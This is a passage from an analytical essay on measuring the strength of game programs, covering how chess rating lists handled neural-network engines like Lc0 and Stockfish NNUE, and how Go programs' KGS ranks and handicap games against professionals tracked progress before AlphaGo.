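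By November 2019 CCRL was testing neural-network engines on graphics cards. In Banks (2019), *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (23rd November 2019)*, Pohl asked how fast Lc0 had been relative to its opponents. Banks did not know offhand, but quoted a comment that this was irrelevant to a rating list, since if Lc0 beats one engine on a single processor and loses to another on 32 cores, both results are correct. That is true, but a reader who doesn't know the hardware can't tell how much of Lc0's rating came from the graphics card. CCRL also had no policy on which network to use, and testers were free to choose, according to a participant in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (11th September 2021)* (2021).

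CEGT kept the equipment constant instead. In *Lc0 and future of rating lists* (2019), a CEGT tester called Lc0 and its mid-range graphics card a "black box" and planned to use the same two machines for the next year or two. This makes successive versions of Lc0 comparable, but the choice of card still affects their ratings relative to other engines.

SSDF had the least trouble because it had always rated a program together with its computer. It ran Lc0 on an RTX 3060 Ti graphics card. Sandin (2021), *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28*, lists Lc0 first at 3581, eight points ahead of Stockfish 13 on the Ryzen 1800X. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) lists a later version of Lc0 first at 3591, although it had beaten Stockfish 13 by only 20½–19½. The Ryzen was several years old and the graphics card was much newer, so Lc0's lead is weak evidence of which program was better.

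Anyone who wants a history of engines on ordinary processors can leave out Lc0 without changing the record much, since the best Stockfish version was only a few points behind Lc0 at the end of 2022 and 2023.

Schröder's list of very short games is more favourable to Lc0. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Schröder, 2026) states that Lc0 has an RTX 4080 card to itself, while Stockfish runs on one thread of a 16-core computer. *Further testing Leela-0.32*, which drew similar complaints about its conditions, reports that Lc0 scored 60.8% in its first 1,005 games against Reckless 0.8, a lead of 76 points. A forum member objected that Lc0 would have no chance against Stockfish on 16 cores.

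Graphics cards also limit the number of games testers can run. According to Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, one card can play only one Lc0 game at a time, while 20 games between ordinary engines run at once. Pohl therefore has Lc0 play 1,000 games against Stockfish 15.1 and adds the resulting rating to a list whose other engines each play 15,000 games against a range of opponents.

### Why no exchange rate is neutral

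Testers often compare Lc0's speed with its opponent's by using the Leela ratio:

Leela ratio = 875 × Lc0's positions per second / the opponent's positions per second

A ratio of 1 matches the relative speeds in AlphaZero's first match, in which Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero (70 million against 80,000). AlwaysHasIt's card examined about 4,000 positions a second, which gives a ratio of 0.58 against an engine examining 6 million.

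DeepMind's match was one choice of hardware, so a ratio of 1 is not especially fair. The ratio also changes with thinking time. In *Lc0 and future of rating lists*, the CEGT tester put it at 1.25 to 1.3 for 10 seconds a move and 1.60 to 1.75 for two minutes a move on the same equipment. Software can change it too, as when NNUE halved Stockfish's speed and so doubled Lc0's ratio against it on the same computers. To restore the old ratio, a tester would have had to halve Lc0's speed because Stockfish had improved.

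Comparing the hardware by price gives a different answer. In the discussion of Schröder's list, the engine programmer Andreas Matthies valued Stockfish's single thread at about €62.50, a sixteenth of a €1,000 processor. He put Lc0's share of the equipment at more than €1,062.50, at least 17 times as much. Matching the two by price would give Stockfish roughly the whole processor, but the match would shift with graphics card prices even if the programs stayed the same. Matching them by energy use would require yet another setup. Jonathan Rosenthal, another engine programmer, doubted that any fair configuration exists.

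### Did Stockfish 12 cause a jump?

NNUE allows a cleaner test. Before releasing Stockfish 12, its developers played the new evaluation against the old one in the same engine. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives these results:

| Conditions | Games | Draws | Gain from NNUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread, 10 s + 0.1 s a move | 60,000 | 45% | 93 ± 2 |
| 8 threads, 20 s + 0.2 s a move | 40,000 | 61% | 89 ± 2 |

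The gain from NNUE hardly fell when each side had about 16 times as much processor time. NNUE also halved the search speed, so its better evaluation had to make up for that loss before it could add any strength. By its release, Stockfish 12 was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

Version 12 was an unusually large step. Stockfish's developers put version 14 at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a gain of about 80 points a year over five years. If version 12 contributed 130 of those points, the other releases averaged about 54 a year, so version 12 added as much as they did in a little over two years. These figures are approximate because gains measured in different matches don't add up exactly.

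SSDF's list shows no such step. In the online table of year-end leaders, the top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, from 3529 to 3573. It had risen by an average of 54 points a year over the previous three years, helped by the new computer of 2017. Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, may have contributed more than half of the 2020 rise. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* places Stockfish 11 25 points above Stockfish 10, and Stockfish 12 19 points above Stockfish 11.

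The 19-point gain has a margin of error of at most about 44 points, but even a 63-point gain would be less than half of the 130 points the developers reported. Both figures can be right for their own conditions, given the draws in SSDF's long games and the developers' use of self-play.

CCRL and CEGT also show no lasting change of pace. In Schröder's collection of one-processor ratings, Stockfish 14 (2021) is 205 points above Stockfish 8 (2016) on CCRL's list and 272 above it on CEGT's. The table compares these gains with the period just before:

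| Engines compared | CCRL, points a year | CEGT, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo 8 (2014) to Stockfish 8 (2016) | 47 | 83 |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) to Stockfish 14 (2021) | 41 | 54 |

Progress was slower on both lists in the second period, even though NNUE arrived during it. A five-year average could hide one sudden jump, and CCRL's old draw parameter compressed its top ratings. But if NNUE had permanently sped up progress, there should be some sign of it, particularly in CEGT's figures. SSDF's top rating rose by only 13 points in the three years after 2020.

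NNUE gave Stockfish a single large improvement and then a series of others, as the network's advantage over the old evaluation kept growing. In August 2020 the developers used the network only in fairly balanced positions and kept the old evaluation for the others. *Stockfish NNUE* puts the gain from this mixture at about 20 points. The developers removed the old evaluation altogether in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*.

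### Engines below the top

Lower-ranked engines draw less often, so their ratings should show a gain more clearly. Three engines on SSDF's December 2022 list appear both before and after they adopted neural networks, always on the Ryzen 1800X:

| Without a network | With a network | Gain | Margin of error (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 (3535) | Stockfish 12 (3554) | 19 | about 44 |
| Komodo 14 (3461) | Dragon (3542) | 81 | about 45 |
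| Booot 6.5 (3429) | Booot 7 (3471) | 42 | about 60 |

Komodo and Booot gained more than Stockfish, as expected if draws hide part of the improvement among the strongest programs. But only Komodo's gain is clearly larger than its margin of error, and new versions contain other changes besides the network.

Arasan improved even more. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, version 23.4 is 202 points above version 21.2 on the same Q6600 processor. On the scale of the July 2020 list, the leading rating on that processor rose by only 144 points between the end of 2008 and the end of 2016. SSDF doesn't say in its commentaries which versions of Arasan had a neural network, so the 202 points can't all be attributed to NNUE.

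On the Ryzen, Arasan's rating rose from 3279 (version 21.2) to 3363 (22.3), 3452 (23.01) and 3524 (23.4). The gains of 84, 89 and 72 points are so similar that the introduction of a neural network does not stand out, whichever version introduced it. The 3279 rating comes from the July 2020 list, but SSDF's scale had moved little since then.

The gap to the leader did narrow. Arasan 21.2 was 279 points behind SSDF's top entry in July 2020, and Arasan 23.4 was 86 behind in May 2023. Version 23.4 also reached 3439 on the old Q6600, level with Stockfish 9's 3437 on the same processor. Rebel returned to the list in May 2023 with a neural network and a rating of 3544, five points below Stockfish 12.

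Networks probably made it easier for these engines to catch up. A programmer can train a network on positions that an engine has already evaluated, instead of spending years choosing and tuning features by hand. But weaker engines also have more known improvements left to adopt, so some would have gained on the leaders anyway.

### Computing that the lists don't count

A rating list gives the hardware used to play its games, but not the hardware used to train the network. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, but its training used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours just to generate games. That is about 45,000 TPU-hours, which would have taken the four TPUs used in the match about 15 months.

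Stockfish runs on an ordinary processor, but its strength also depends on computing done before the game. Its developers trained the first NNUE networks on millions of positions that an engine had evaluated by searching several moves ahead. The networks learned to estimate the results of those searches almost instantly, which moved some of the computing from the game to training. For version 14, the developers also worked with the Lc0 team, so Stockfish's rating on a Ryzen can partly reflect computing that Lc0 did on graphics cards.

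The lists never counted the computing used to develop older engines either. Stockfish's developers had long used volunteers' computers to test and tune its handwritten evaluation. The omission mattered more once engines used trained networks, because computing done for one engine could now directly improve another's evaluation.

Neural networks therefore made chess ratings less comparable over time, though the public lists show no clear break in level or slope. Testing Stockfish 11 and 12 on the same Ryzen still fairly compares how well each plays on that computer, but the difference between them no longer measures better programming alone. SSDF's data make it possible to separate hardware progress from software progress by holding the playing computer constant. This method counts all the computing used in training as software.

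## What do the server ranks of Go programs show before AlphaGo?

The best rank a Go program held on the KGS server rose from about 7 kyu in 2006 to 6 dan in 2012, then stayed there until January 2016. Programs earned these ranks against people, so KGS did not need the separate calibration that SSDF used for chess computers. But the Go programs reached the highest ranks in very fast games and had weaker results in slower ones.

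### How KGS calculated ranks

KGS ranked people and programs, which Go players call bots, in one pool. Under KGS's *Rating System*, only ranked games played on the full 19×19 board in the last 180 days with at most six handicap stones counted. According to KGS's *Bot FAQ*, a bot could have a rank if an administrator approved it.

KGS's *Rating System Math* gives this formula for an even game:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (B's rank − A's rank)))

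The KGS rating formula uses the same curve as the Elo formula, with ranks in place of rating points. In a handicap game, KGS subtracts one rank from White for each stone and adjusts for any unusual komi.

The number k sets how much a rank is worth, and KGS varied it with the players' strength. In a 2011 forum thread, *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, a member gave an example of a 7-dan playing a 2-dan, where one more handicap stone raised Black's chance of winning from 50% to 79%. At that level, a rank is therefore worth about 230 Elo points, and k is about 1.3.

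KGS gave each player the rank that made their actual results most likely. Changing one player's rank affected the calculation for all their opponents, so the server kept recalculating everyone's rank in turn. It gave more weight to recent games and to games against opponents with well-established ranks. Another member of the thread estimated that, for someone who plays at a steady rate, the last month's games determine about 40% of their rank and the last three months' games about 80%.

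William Shubert, who developed KGS, explained in the thread that he had tested the system by calculating ranks without the latest month of games and using them to predict that month's results. He preferred the method that gave the actual results the highest probability. In his example, one method gives the winners of two games chances of 50% and 60%, and another gives them 80% and 40%. Multiplying the chances gives 0.30 and 0.32, so the second method is slightly better. He also scored handicap games separately, because he wanted the ranks to produce fair handicaps.

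Unlike the chess engines, bots on KGS kept playing people, whose ranks came from their own recent games. In March 2012 the program Zen played 44 rated games on KGS in about a day and a half. At that rate, it would have passed the 337 games used for SSDF's 1991 calibration in under two weeks.

KGS still needed an anchor. *Rating System Math* mentions an "anchor system" but does not describe it. If people on the server improved while their average rank stayed the same, an unchanged program would gradually lose rank.

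### Monte Carlo tree search

Most of the rise came after programmers adopted a new way of choosing moves in 2006. Before then, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, faster processors had hardly helped Go programs, because the best algorithms made poor use of extra computing power. Rules that judge an unfinished Go position are also hard to write, so programs could not rely on the kind of evaluation that worked in chess.

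Monte Carlo tree search avoids writing such rules. The program plays the position out to the end thousands of times, choosing many of the moves at random, and counts how often each side wins. It stores the results in a tree of moves and uses them to decide which move to explore next. In the version that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in September 2006, the program explores the move with the highest value of:

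share of playouts won + C × √(ln(all playouts) / playouts of this move)

The constant C controls how much the program explores moves it has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the program has tried two moves, winning 60 of 100 playouts with one and 5 of 10 with the other. Their values are 0.82 and 1.19, so it tries the second move next, even though that move has won less often. As the second move gets more playouts, its bonus shrinks, and the program returns to the first unless the second does better. AlphaZero's search is similar but judges positions with a neural network instead of playouts.

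More playouts give better estimates, so faster computers made these programs stronger. They succeeded on small boards first. According to the tournament results on Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info, Coulom's program Crazy Stone won on the 9×9 board at the Computer Olympiad of May 2006, while the older GNU Go won on the full board. In June 2007, MoGo, a Monte Carlo program from a French team, won on the full board.

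### The best ranks up to 2015

The "KGS Bot Ratings" page on Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, recorded when programs reached each rank. According to Grace, the page counted a rank only if the program held it for at least 20 rated games in a row. A rating based on 20 games between equals has a margin of error of about 150 Elo points either way, or two-thirds of a rank for strong amateurs. KGS also used a program's earlier games to calculate its rank, so most established ranks were more certain than this.

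The following table lists the main steps, including two that did not set a new record:

| Date | Program (account) | Rank | Hardware | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2006 | GNU Go (gnugo3pt8) | 7 kyu | – | – |
| Mid-2009 | Zen | 1 dan | – | – |
| August 2010 | Zen (Zen19) | 3 dan | – | about 15 s a move |
| Mid-2011 | Crazy Stone (bonobot) | 5 dan, for a few days | – | 15 s a move |
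| June 2011 | Zen (Zen19D) | 5 dan | six PCs, 26 cores | 15 s a move |
| January 2012 | Zen (Zen19S) | 5 dan | – | 20 min, then 30 s a move |
| March 2012 | Zen (Zen19D) | 6 dan | – | 15 s a move |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan | – | – |

GNU Go's row stands in for the best program before Monte Carlo tree search. GNU Go won or shared at least one division in 10 of the first 18 KGS computer tournaments, up to September 2006. Its rank of 7 kyu comes from *Conditions for Entry*, the rules for those tournaments. Members of a 2010 forum thread, *GnuGo*, gave a similar rank of 6 to 8 kyu. But the account name suggests version 3.8, which came out after 2006, so the best program in 2006 may have been a little weaker than 7 kyu.

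MoGo and Crazy Stone were the leading Go programs after GNU Go and before Zen. A professional who lost a handicap game to MoGo in 2008 estimated its strength at 2 or 3 dan, but it was running on an 800-node supercomputer.

Most of the dates for Zen come from yoyoma (2010), a forum member who followed the bots closely, in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* and two later threads. *Computers reach 5d on KGS* reported that Crazy Stone had reached 5 dan before Zen but soon fell back to 4 dan. Zen seemed to hold its rank. It ran on a cluster of one six-core and five four-core PCs.

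Zen's promotion to 6 dan seems justified for games at that speed. It won only seven of its first 14 rated games at that rank, but yoyoma soon reported a score of 62% in 58 games in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). If the handicaps were fair, Zen was playing about 0.4 ranks stronger than 6 dan, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.8.

### Ranks gained per year

The British Go Association puts a program written by Jon Diamond in 1973 at about 20 to 25 kyu. With that estimate as the starting point, the record divides into four periods:

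| Period | Change in the best rank | Ranks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to September 2006 | 20–25 kyu to 7 kyu | 0.4–0.5 |
| September 2006 to mid-2009 | 7 kyu to 1 dan | 2.5 |
| Mid-2009 to March 2012 | 1 dan to 6 dan | 1.8 |
| March 2012 to December 2015 | none | 0 |

Programs therefore improved five or six times as fast in the first years of Monte Carlo tree search as they had before it. The earliest figure is the least reliable, given David Fotland's warning about data from before KGS. If Diamond's program was really 30 kyu, the early rate would rise to 0.7 ranks a year, still far below the later rates.

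Grace found progress of about one rank a year after 2006, both for the account Zen19 and in the data from Sensei's Library. This is slower than the progress in the table, which switches to whichever account was strongest, while Zen19 was a single account. Both methods show programs improving faster after 2006 than before, but the size of the increase depends on the method.

Some of the later gain came from hardware. Grace estimates that each doubling of computing power adds about 100 Elo points, so going from four cores to 26 would add about 270 points, or a little over one rank. The real gain was probably smaller, because programs gained less on clusters of separate computers in the experiments Grace cites. If Zen19 was running on an ordinary four-core PC in August 2010, the cluster could explain about half of its rise from 3 to 5 dan by June 2011.

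The standstill after March 2012 surprised people who followed the bots. In yoyoma's poll that month, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years, but it took almost four. Progress had slowed, since 3¾ years at the earlier rate would have added almost seven ranks. It may not have stopped, because a program could gain nearly a full rank and still show as 6 dan, and Crazy Stone caught up with Zen during this period.

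### Fast games

Bots did better in fast games, and the comparison is easiest for Zen because it played at different speeds under different accounts:

| Date | Fast games | Slower games |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 3 dan | between 1 kyu and 1 dan |
| June 2011 | 5 dan | 4 dan (its team's estimate) |
| March 2012 | 6 dan | 5 dan |

The gap between ranks in fast and slow games shrank from between two and three ranks to one. In August 2010 the slower account, Zen19N, played games with 30 minutes a side, followed by 30 seconds a move. By March 2012 it had risen from the border of 1 dan to 5 dan, or about 2.8 ranks a year, which was faster than the rise in fast games. Zen19N also ran on slower hardware than Zen19D in 2012, so thinking time may explain less than the full one-rank gap that year.

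A rank on KGS does not depend on the speed of the games. If people earn their ranks in slower games and then play a bot at 15 seconds a move, they play below their ranks and the bot's rank comes out too high. Some people kept separate accounts for fast games, which reduces this error.

In the 2010 thread, several players doubted Zen's 3 dan for this reason. One of them, topazg, thought 1 kyu or 1 dan much more likely, which was also Zen's rank in the slower games. Another, Bantari, doubted that Many Faces of Go, then ranked 1 dan in games at 10 seconds a move, was even 5 kyu most of the time. He had watched it repeatedly miss simple sequences that a much weaker player would see.

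Ingo Althöfer, a member who used such programs to analyse games, replied that bad-looking moves were normal for them. A Monte Carlo program maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it often starts playing desperate moves when it estimates that chance at 40% or less. Its rank depends on how often it wins, and its worst moves are a poor guide to that. Bantari's other question, whether a rank earned in fast games would hold in slow ones, was a better objection, and Zen's accounts show that it often did not.

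### Other reasons to doubt a rank

Bots earned their KGS ranks mostly against casual opponents, who had little reason to study a bot's weaknesses. People who played the same bot many times could learn to beat it, and a member in *Pros making progress against AI* (2017) pointed out that this made those players' own ranks too high. For example, one player in the *GnuGo* thread could consistently beat GNU Go, which played very passively, but could not hold 6 kyu against people. A bot's rank therefore combines its results against newcomers and regulars, and may overstate its strength against someone who has prepared.

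People who often played the ranked GNU Go bots on KGS got part of their own ranks from those games, so the human scale was not entirely independent of the programs. According to a member in *how do i get a ranked/rated game on KGS?*, the server had an unofficial policy of not ranking any more of these bots because it already had too many.

Ranks also responded slowly to improvement. Shubert's system treats a player's strength as constant over the games it counts. He had tried letting each player improve at a steady rate, but this did not improve the predictions. Programs, however, can improve suddenly with a new version. Based on the estimate of how much recent games count, a bot that became two ranks stronger overnight and kept its account would show a gain of only about 0.8 ranks after a month and 1.6 after three. In *A Curious Case Study in KGS Ranks* (2014), a member complained that people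 who play often must win at least 70% of their games for weeks or months to gain a rank. Some dates in the record may therefore be a few months late, except where a new version started with a new account.

Having several accounts also gave a program more chances to reach a new rank by luck. Zen had at least four accounts by 2012, and a history of its best rank is based on whichever account was highest at the time. The same selection effect made many new leaders on the Swedish chess list fall later. Crazy Stone's brief spell at 5 dan may have been due to such luck, and the 20-game rule of Sensei's Library excludes only the shortest such spells.

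The whole scale could also have shifted. Shubert described how this can happen on a small scale, when the ranks of friends who mostly play each other drift away from everyone else's. GNU Go allows a rough check because its strength changed little after Monte Carlo programs overtook it. Players put it at 6 to 8 kyu in 2010, and *Conditions for Entry*, which mentions a change made in June 2016, still gives 7 kyu. The scale around 7 kyu therefore probably did not move by much more than a rank, unless those rules quote an old figure. The scale could still have shifted around 6 dan, where there are far fewer players.

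The strength that a rank of 6 dan represented varied between rating systems. The British Go Association judged a KGS rank to be slightly weaker than the same European rank, about equal to the American one and rather stronger than the Japanese one.

### The Tromp and Dickhut matches

Two challenges tested programs in slower games against people who took the matches seriously. At the end of 2010, John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, beat Many Faces of Go in a best-of-five match for $1,000. The match was intended partly to give the human player a chance to learn the program's weaknesses during play.

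Many Faces of Go had been 1 dan on KGS that August, so the ranks gave each side an even chance of winning the match. Tromp's win is therefore weak evidence that the program's rank was too high, but it fits the pattern of bots doing worse in slower games.

In early 2012 Tromp played a rematch against Zen and lost clearly. Zen's slower account had just reached 5 dan, four ranks above him. At 230 Elo points per rank, Zen would have won 93% of games against him even at 3 dan. The result therefore confirms that Zen had passed 1 dan in slow games, but not that it had reached 5 dan. Zen may also have used weaker hardware in the match than on the server, since yoyoma had noted in 2011 that the 26-core cluster was too expensive to qualify for the bet.

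Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times, was a much harder opponent. In October 2014 he played Crazy Stone without a handicap, seven months after it reached 6 dan on KGS. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1½ points, but Dickhut won the match 3–1. A year later he beat Zen by the same score, again after losing the first game by 1½ points.

These narrow margins do not mean the games were close. In *Human-Computer Go challenge, starting this Saturday* (2014), a member noted that Crazy Stone had led by much more in its win before giving points away, as Monte Carlo programs usually did once their estimated chance of winning was high.

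Two wins in eight games correspond to a level about 0.8 of a rank below Dickhut's, but the 95% interval runs from half a rank above him to more than two ranks below. The KGS ranks suggest a similar gap. In 2012, Zen had been about one rank weaker in slower games than in fast ones, and a KGS 5 dan was slightly weaker than a European 5 dan. That would put a program with a fast rank of 6 dan a little more than one rank below Dickhut.

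## What did handicap games against Go professionals add?

In March 2012 Zen, starting with four stones on the board, beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest grade. Results like this measure the programs' strength without relying on KGS's calculations or on casual opponents. They put the best programs of 2012 to 2015 at about 5 dan, close to their server ranks. But each game is weak evidence, and there are several reasons to doubt exhibition games.

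### From stones to ranks

A program that wins half its games against a professional with a four-stone handicap is slightly less than four stones weaker. The first stone only removes White's komi of about 7 points, which gives Black the equivalent of half a move, while each further stone gives Black a whole extra move. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* therefore counts n stones as n − ½. By this rule, two stones are worth one and a half moves, or about 21 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values two stones at roughly 18 points.

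The calculation also needs the professional's strength in amateur grades:

program's rank = professional's rank on the amateur scale − (stones − ½)

computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as a 9-dan amateur, so a program that needs four stones from one is 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan. The European Go Federation, or EGF, makes the same half-stone correction but places a 9-dan professional at 9.4 on the amateur scale, which gives 5.9 dan.

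When Zen beat Takemiya, it was ranked 5 dan on KGS in slower games and 6 dan in fast ones. American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reports that Zen ran on the same four PCs as its KGS accounts, and that it was 5 dan on KGS at speeds similar to the match's. According to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2012* (2012), the commentator, the professional Meien O, thought Zen might be as strong as a strong Japanese 6-dan amateur. Japanese grades are easier to reach than KGS ranks, so his estimate is consistent with Zen's KGS rank.

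The conversion is less reliable for large handicaps. KGS itself warns that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear.

### The games

The table shows a selection from computer-go.info's list of games between people and leading programs. Professional grades have a "p". An asterisk marks games from the Densei-sen, a yearly event in Tokyo at which the two best programs from a computer tournament played a professional. The margins and times for those games come from *Densei matches*, a page on the website of CWI, a Dutch research institute.

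| Date | Opponent | Program | Hardware | Stones | Time for each side | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | three young 5-dans | Goliath | – | 17 | – | won all 3 |
| July 1997 | Janice Kim 1p | HandTalk | – | 25 | – | lost |
| Nov 1997 | three trainees | HandTalk | – | 11 | – | won 2 of 3 |
| Nov 2000 | three trainees | Wulu | – | 9 | – | lost all 3 |
| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu 5p | MoGo | 4 to 256 cores | 9 | – | lost |
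| Aug 2008 | Myungwan Kim 8p | MoGo | 3,200 cores | 9 | – | won |
| Sept 2008 | Kaori Aoba 4p | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | 8 | – | won |
| Sept 2008 | Myungwan Kim 8p | MoGo | 800 cores | 7 | 15 min, then 90 min | lost both |
| Dec 2008 | Kaori Aoba 4p | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | 7 | – | won |
| Feb 2009 | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | MoGo | 640 cores | 7 | – | lost 3 of 4 |
| Nov 2010 | Kaori Aoba 4p | Zen | 26 cores | 6 | – | won |
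| Aug 2011 | Kozo Hayashi 6p | Zen | 26 cores | 5 | – | won |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | Zen | four PCs | 5 | 30 min + 60 s a move | won by 11 |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | Zen | four PCs | 4 | 30 min + 60 s a move | won by 20 |
| June 2012 | Joanne Missingham 6p | Zen | – | 4 | – | lost |
| March 2013* | Yoshio Ishida 9p | Crazy Stone | – | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | won by 2½ |
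| March 2013* | Yoshio Ishida 9p | Zen | – | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | lost |
| March 2014* | Norimoto Yoda 9p | Crazy Stone | – | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | won by 2½ |
| March 2014* | Norimoto Yoda 9p | Zen | – | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | lost |
| March 2015* | Cho Chikun 9p | DolBaram | – | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | won |
| March 2015* | Cho Chikun 9p | Crazy Stone | – | 3 | 30 min + 30 s a move | lost |
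| Nov 2015 | Lian Xiao 7p | DolBaram | – | 4, 5, 6 | – | lost, lost, won |
| Feb 2016 | Atsushi Ida 8p | Zen | 20 cores | 4 | 30 min + 30 s a move | won |
| March 2016* | Koichi Kobayashi 9p | Zen | – | 3 | 30 min + 30 s a move | won by 4½ |
| March 2016* | Koichi Kobayashi 9p | DarkForest | – | 3 | 30 min + 30 s a move | lost |

The sources disagree on a few details. computer-go.info gives Takemiya and Zen three hours each, but American Go E-Journal and the announcement quoted in the forum thread *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* give 30 minutes. The British Go Association also credits Zen with a win over a top professional at a three-stone handicap in June 2013, but computer-go.info identifies the opponent only as a 9 dan on the Tygem server.

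The strength of a handicap result depends on the opponent's rank as well as the number of stones. MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones, and a few weeks later Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with eight. Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues (2008) called Crazy Stone's win a new record because of the smaller handicap. But on computer-go.info's scale both wins correspond to about 1 kyu, with MoGo's a third of a rank higher.

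Following one professional avoids this problem. Between 2008 and 2010, Chou Chun-Hsun gave programs seven stones in at least seven games and lost only one. He lost to Zen when giving it four stones in 2012, but won at the same handicap in 2015. In July 2016 he beat Zen when giving it two stones and lost when giving it three, and a year later he lost to it in even games. In *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018), he remarked that the programs he had once advised were now advising him.

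### What a single win can prove

A program that is too weak for its handicap can still win once. By the EGF's formula, its chance is

1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where D is how many rating points it falls short of the level that would win half the games, and a depends on its rating. For four stones from a 9-dan professional, that level is 5.9 dan. A program of 3.3 dan falls 260 points short, and a is about 88, so it would still win one game in 20. A single win therefore makes it unlikely that the program was weaker than about 3.3 dan, and it sets no upper limit.

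Zen's loss to Ishida at four stones makes it unlikely that Zen was stronger than about 8 dan. Its wins against Takemiya at five and four stones suggest a lower limit of a little over 4 dan, since a program of that strength would have had about one chance in 20 of winning both games. These limits are approximate because they rely on the EGF's conversion of grades into winning chances, which *Elo Win Probability Calculator* criticises as unrealistic.

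The four-stone games are more informative when pooled. Between March 2012 and February 2016, Zen and Crazy Stone together won 10 and lost 8 four-stone games against professionals, counting only games for which computer-go.info identifies the program. Their opponents averaged about 7 dan professional. These results put the two programs at 5 to 5½ dan, with a 95% margin of about 0.7 of a rank either way, which agrees well with their KGS ranks.

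The games also match the stall in progress seen on KGS. Zen and Crazy Stone won six of their eight four-stone games in 2012, two of four in 2013 and 2014, and two of six after that. The decline could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. At three stones, they lost both of their games against professionals before 2016.

Zen's win over Kobayashi corresponds to a strength of 6.5 to 6.9 dan, close to the 7 dan that a program had reached on KGS two months earlier. But a 4.5 dan program would also have had a 5% chance of winning that game. Handicap games were by then becoming less useful for measuring the strongest program, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol without a handicap earlier that month. The last Densei-sen, in 2017, had no handicap, and the professional lost both games.

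### Were the professionals playing in earnest?

The British Go Association doubted how seriously professionals took these exhibitions. If the professionals didn't try hard, the programs' estimated ranks are too high. Takemiya said after his games that he'd had no idea computer Go had come so far, so he probably hadn't studied the program Zen.

Handicap results in the 1990s depended heavily on how well the human knew the program's weaknesses. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, with larger prizes for smaller handicaps. HandTalk won the 11-stone prize in 1997 by beating two of three trainees of about amateur 6 dan, which put the program at about 6 kyu. A year later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had played it many times to learn its weaknesses, gave HandTalk 17 stones and won, which put it at about 21 kyu. His commercial copy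 may have been weaker than the version that won the prize, but hardly by 15 ranks.

Other players who knew the programs' habits could give huge handicaps. Müller reports in *Computer Go Game Records* that Janice Kim won her 25-stone game by only a few points and that the 8-dan professional Michael Redmond beat Many Faces of Go by 367 points at nine stones. Müller gave the same program 29 stones and won. The early handicap games therefore can't establish even a rough rank for a program. According to Computer-go.info, this was less of a problem from 2008, because Monte Carlo programs choose their moves partly at random and an opponent can't count on a particular mistake.

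A recent match shows how well a professional can do with preparation and prize money at stake. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest Go program, and won 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months and earned 50 million won for each win. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin said he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and nobody knows how he would have done without preparation.

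Age is another reason to discount some of the wins. Professionals keep their grades as they get older, and Ishida was 64 when he lost to Crazy Stone (Linnan 2013, *“Crazy Stone” Computer Go Program Defeats Ishida at Japanese UEC Cup*). Treating him as a full-strength 9-dan makes Crazy Stone look stronger than it was.

The programs' even games against strong amateurs provide a check on the handicap results. In 2014 and 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone won 5 and lost 10 of their recorded even games against 5- and 6-dan amateurs, including the eight against Dickhut. These results put them at about 5.3 dan, within roughly one rank. If the professionals had played far below their strength, the handicap games should have given a clearly higher figure.

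### Does handicap play suit programs?

A professional who gives four stones starts far behind and has to complicate the game, while the weaker side can win by playing safely. The American Go E-Journal attributed Zen's win over Takemiya partly to avoiding fights and relying on its good judgement of the whole board, and questioned whether it would do as well when smaller handicaps forced it to take risks. A player in *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* also thought Zen's style was very well suited to handicap games.

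If so, handicap games should make Zen look stronger than even games do. The results against amateurs give no sign of this at four stones, but with so few games, an advantage of half a rank could go unnoticed.

The Monte Carlo programs tended to give away points when ahead, which hurt them in handicap games. With a big lead, they won nearly all their playouts whichever move they tried, so good and careless moves scored almost the same. *Human vs AI handicap go* (2019) describes a remedy in which the program uses a komi larger than the real one. This brings its estimated chance of winning back towards 50%, where playouts better distinguish good moves from bad ones.

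In the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), the 5-dan player macelee described a two-stone handicap game in which Zen led a professional most of the way, then lost because of a silly endgame move. He also wrote that in several of his own games against Crazy Stone, the program played "insane moves" once he was a few points ahead.

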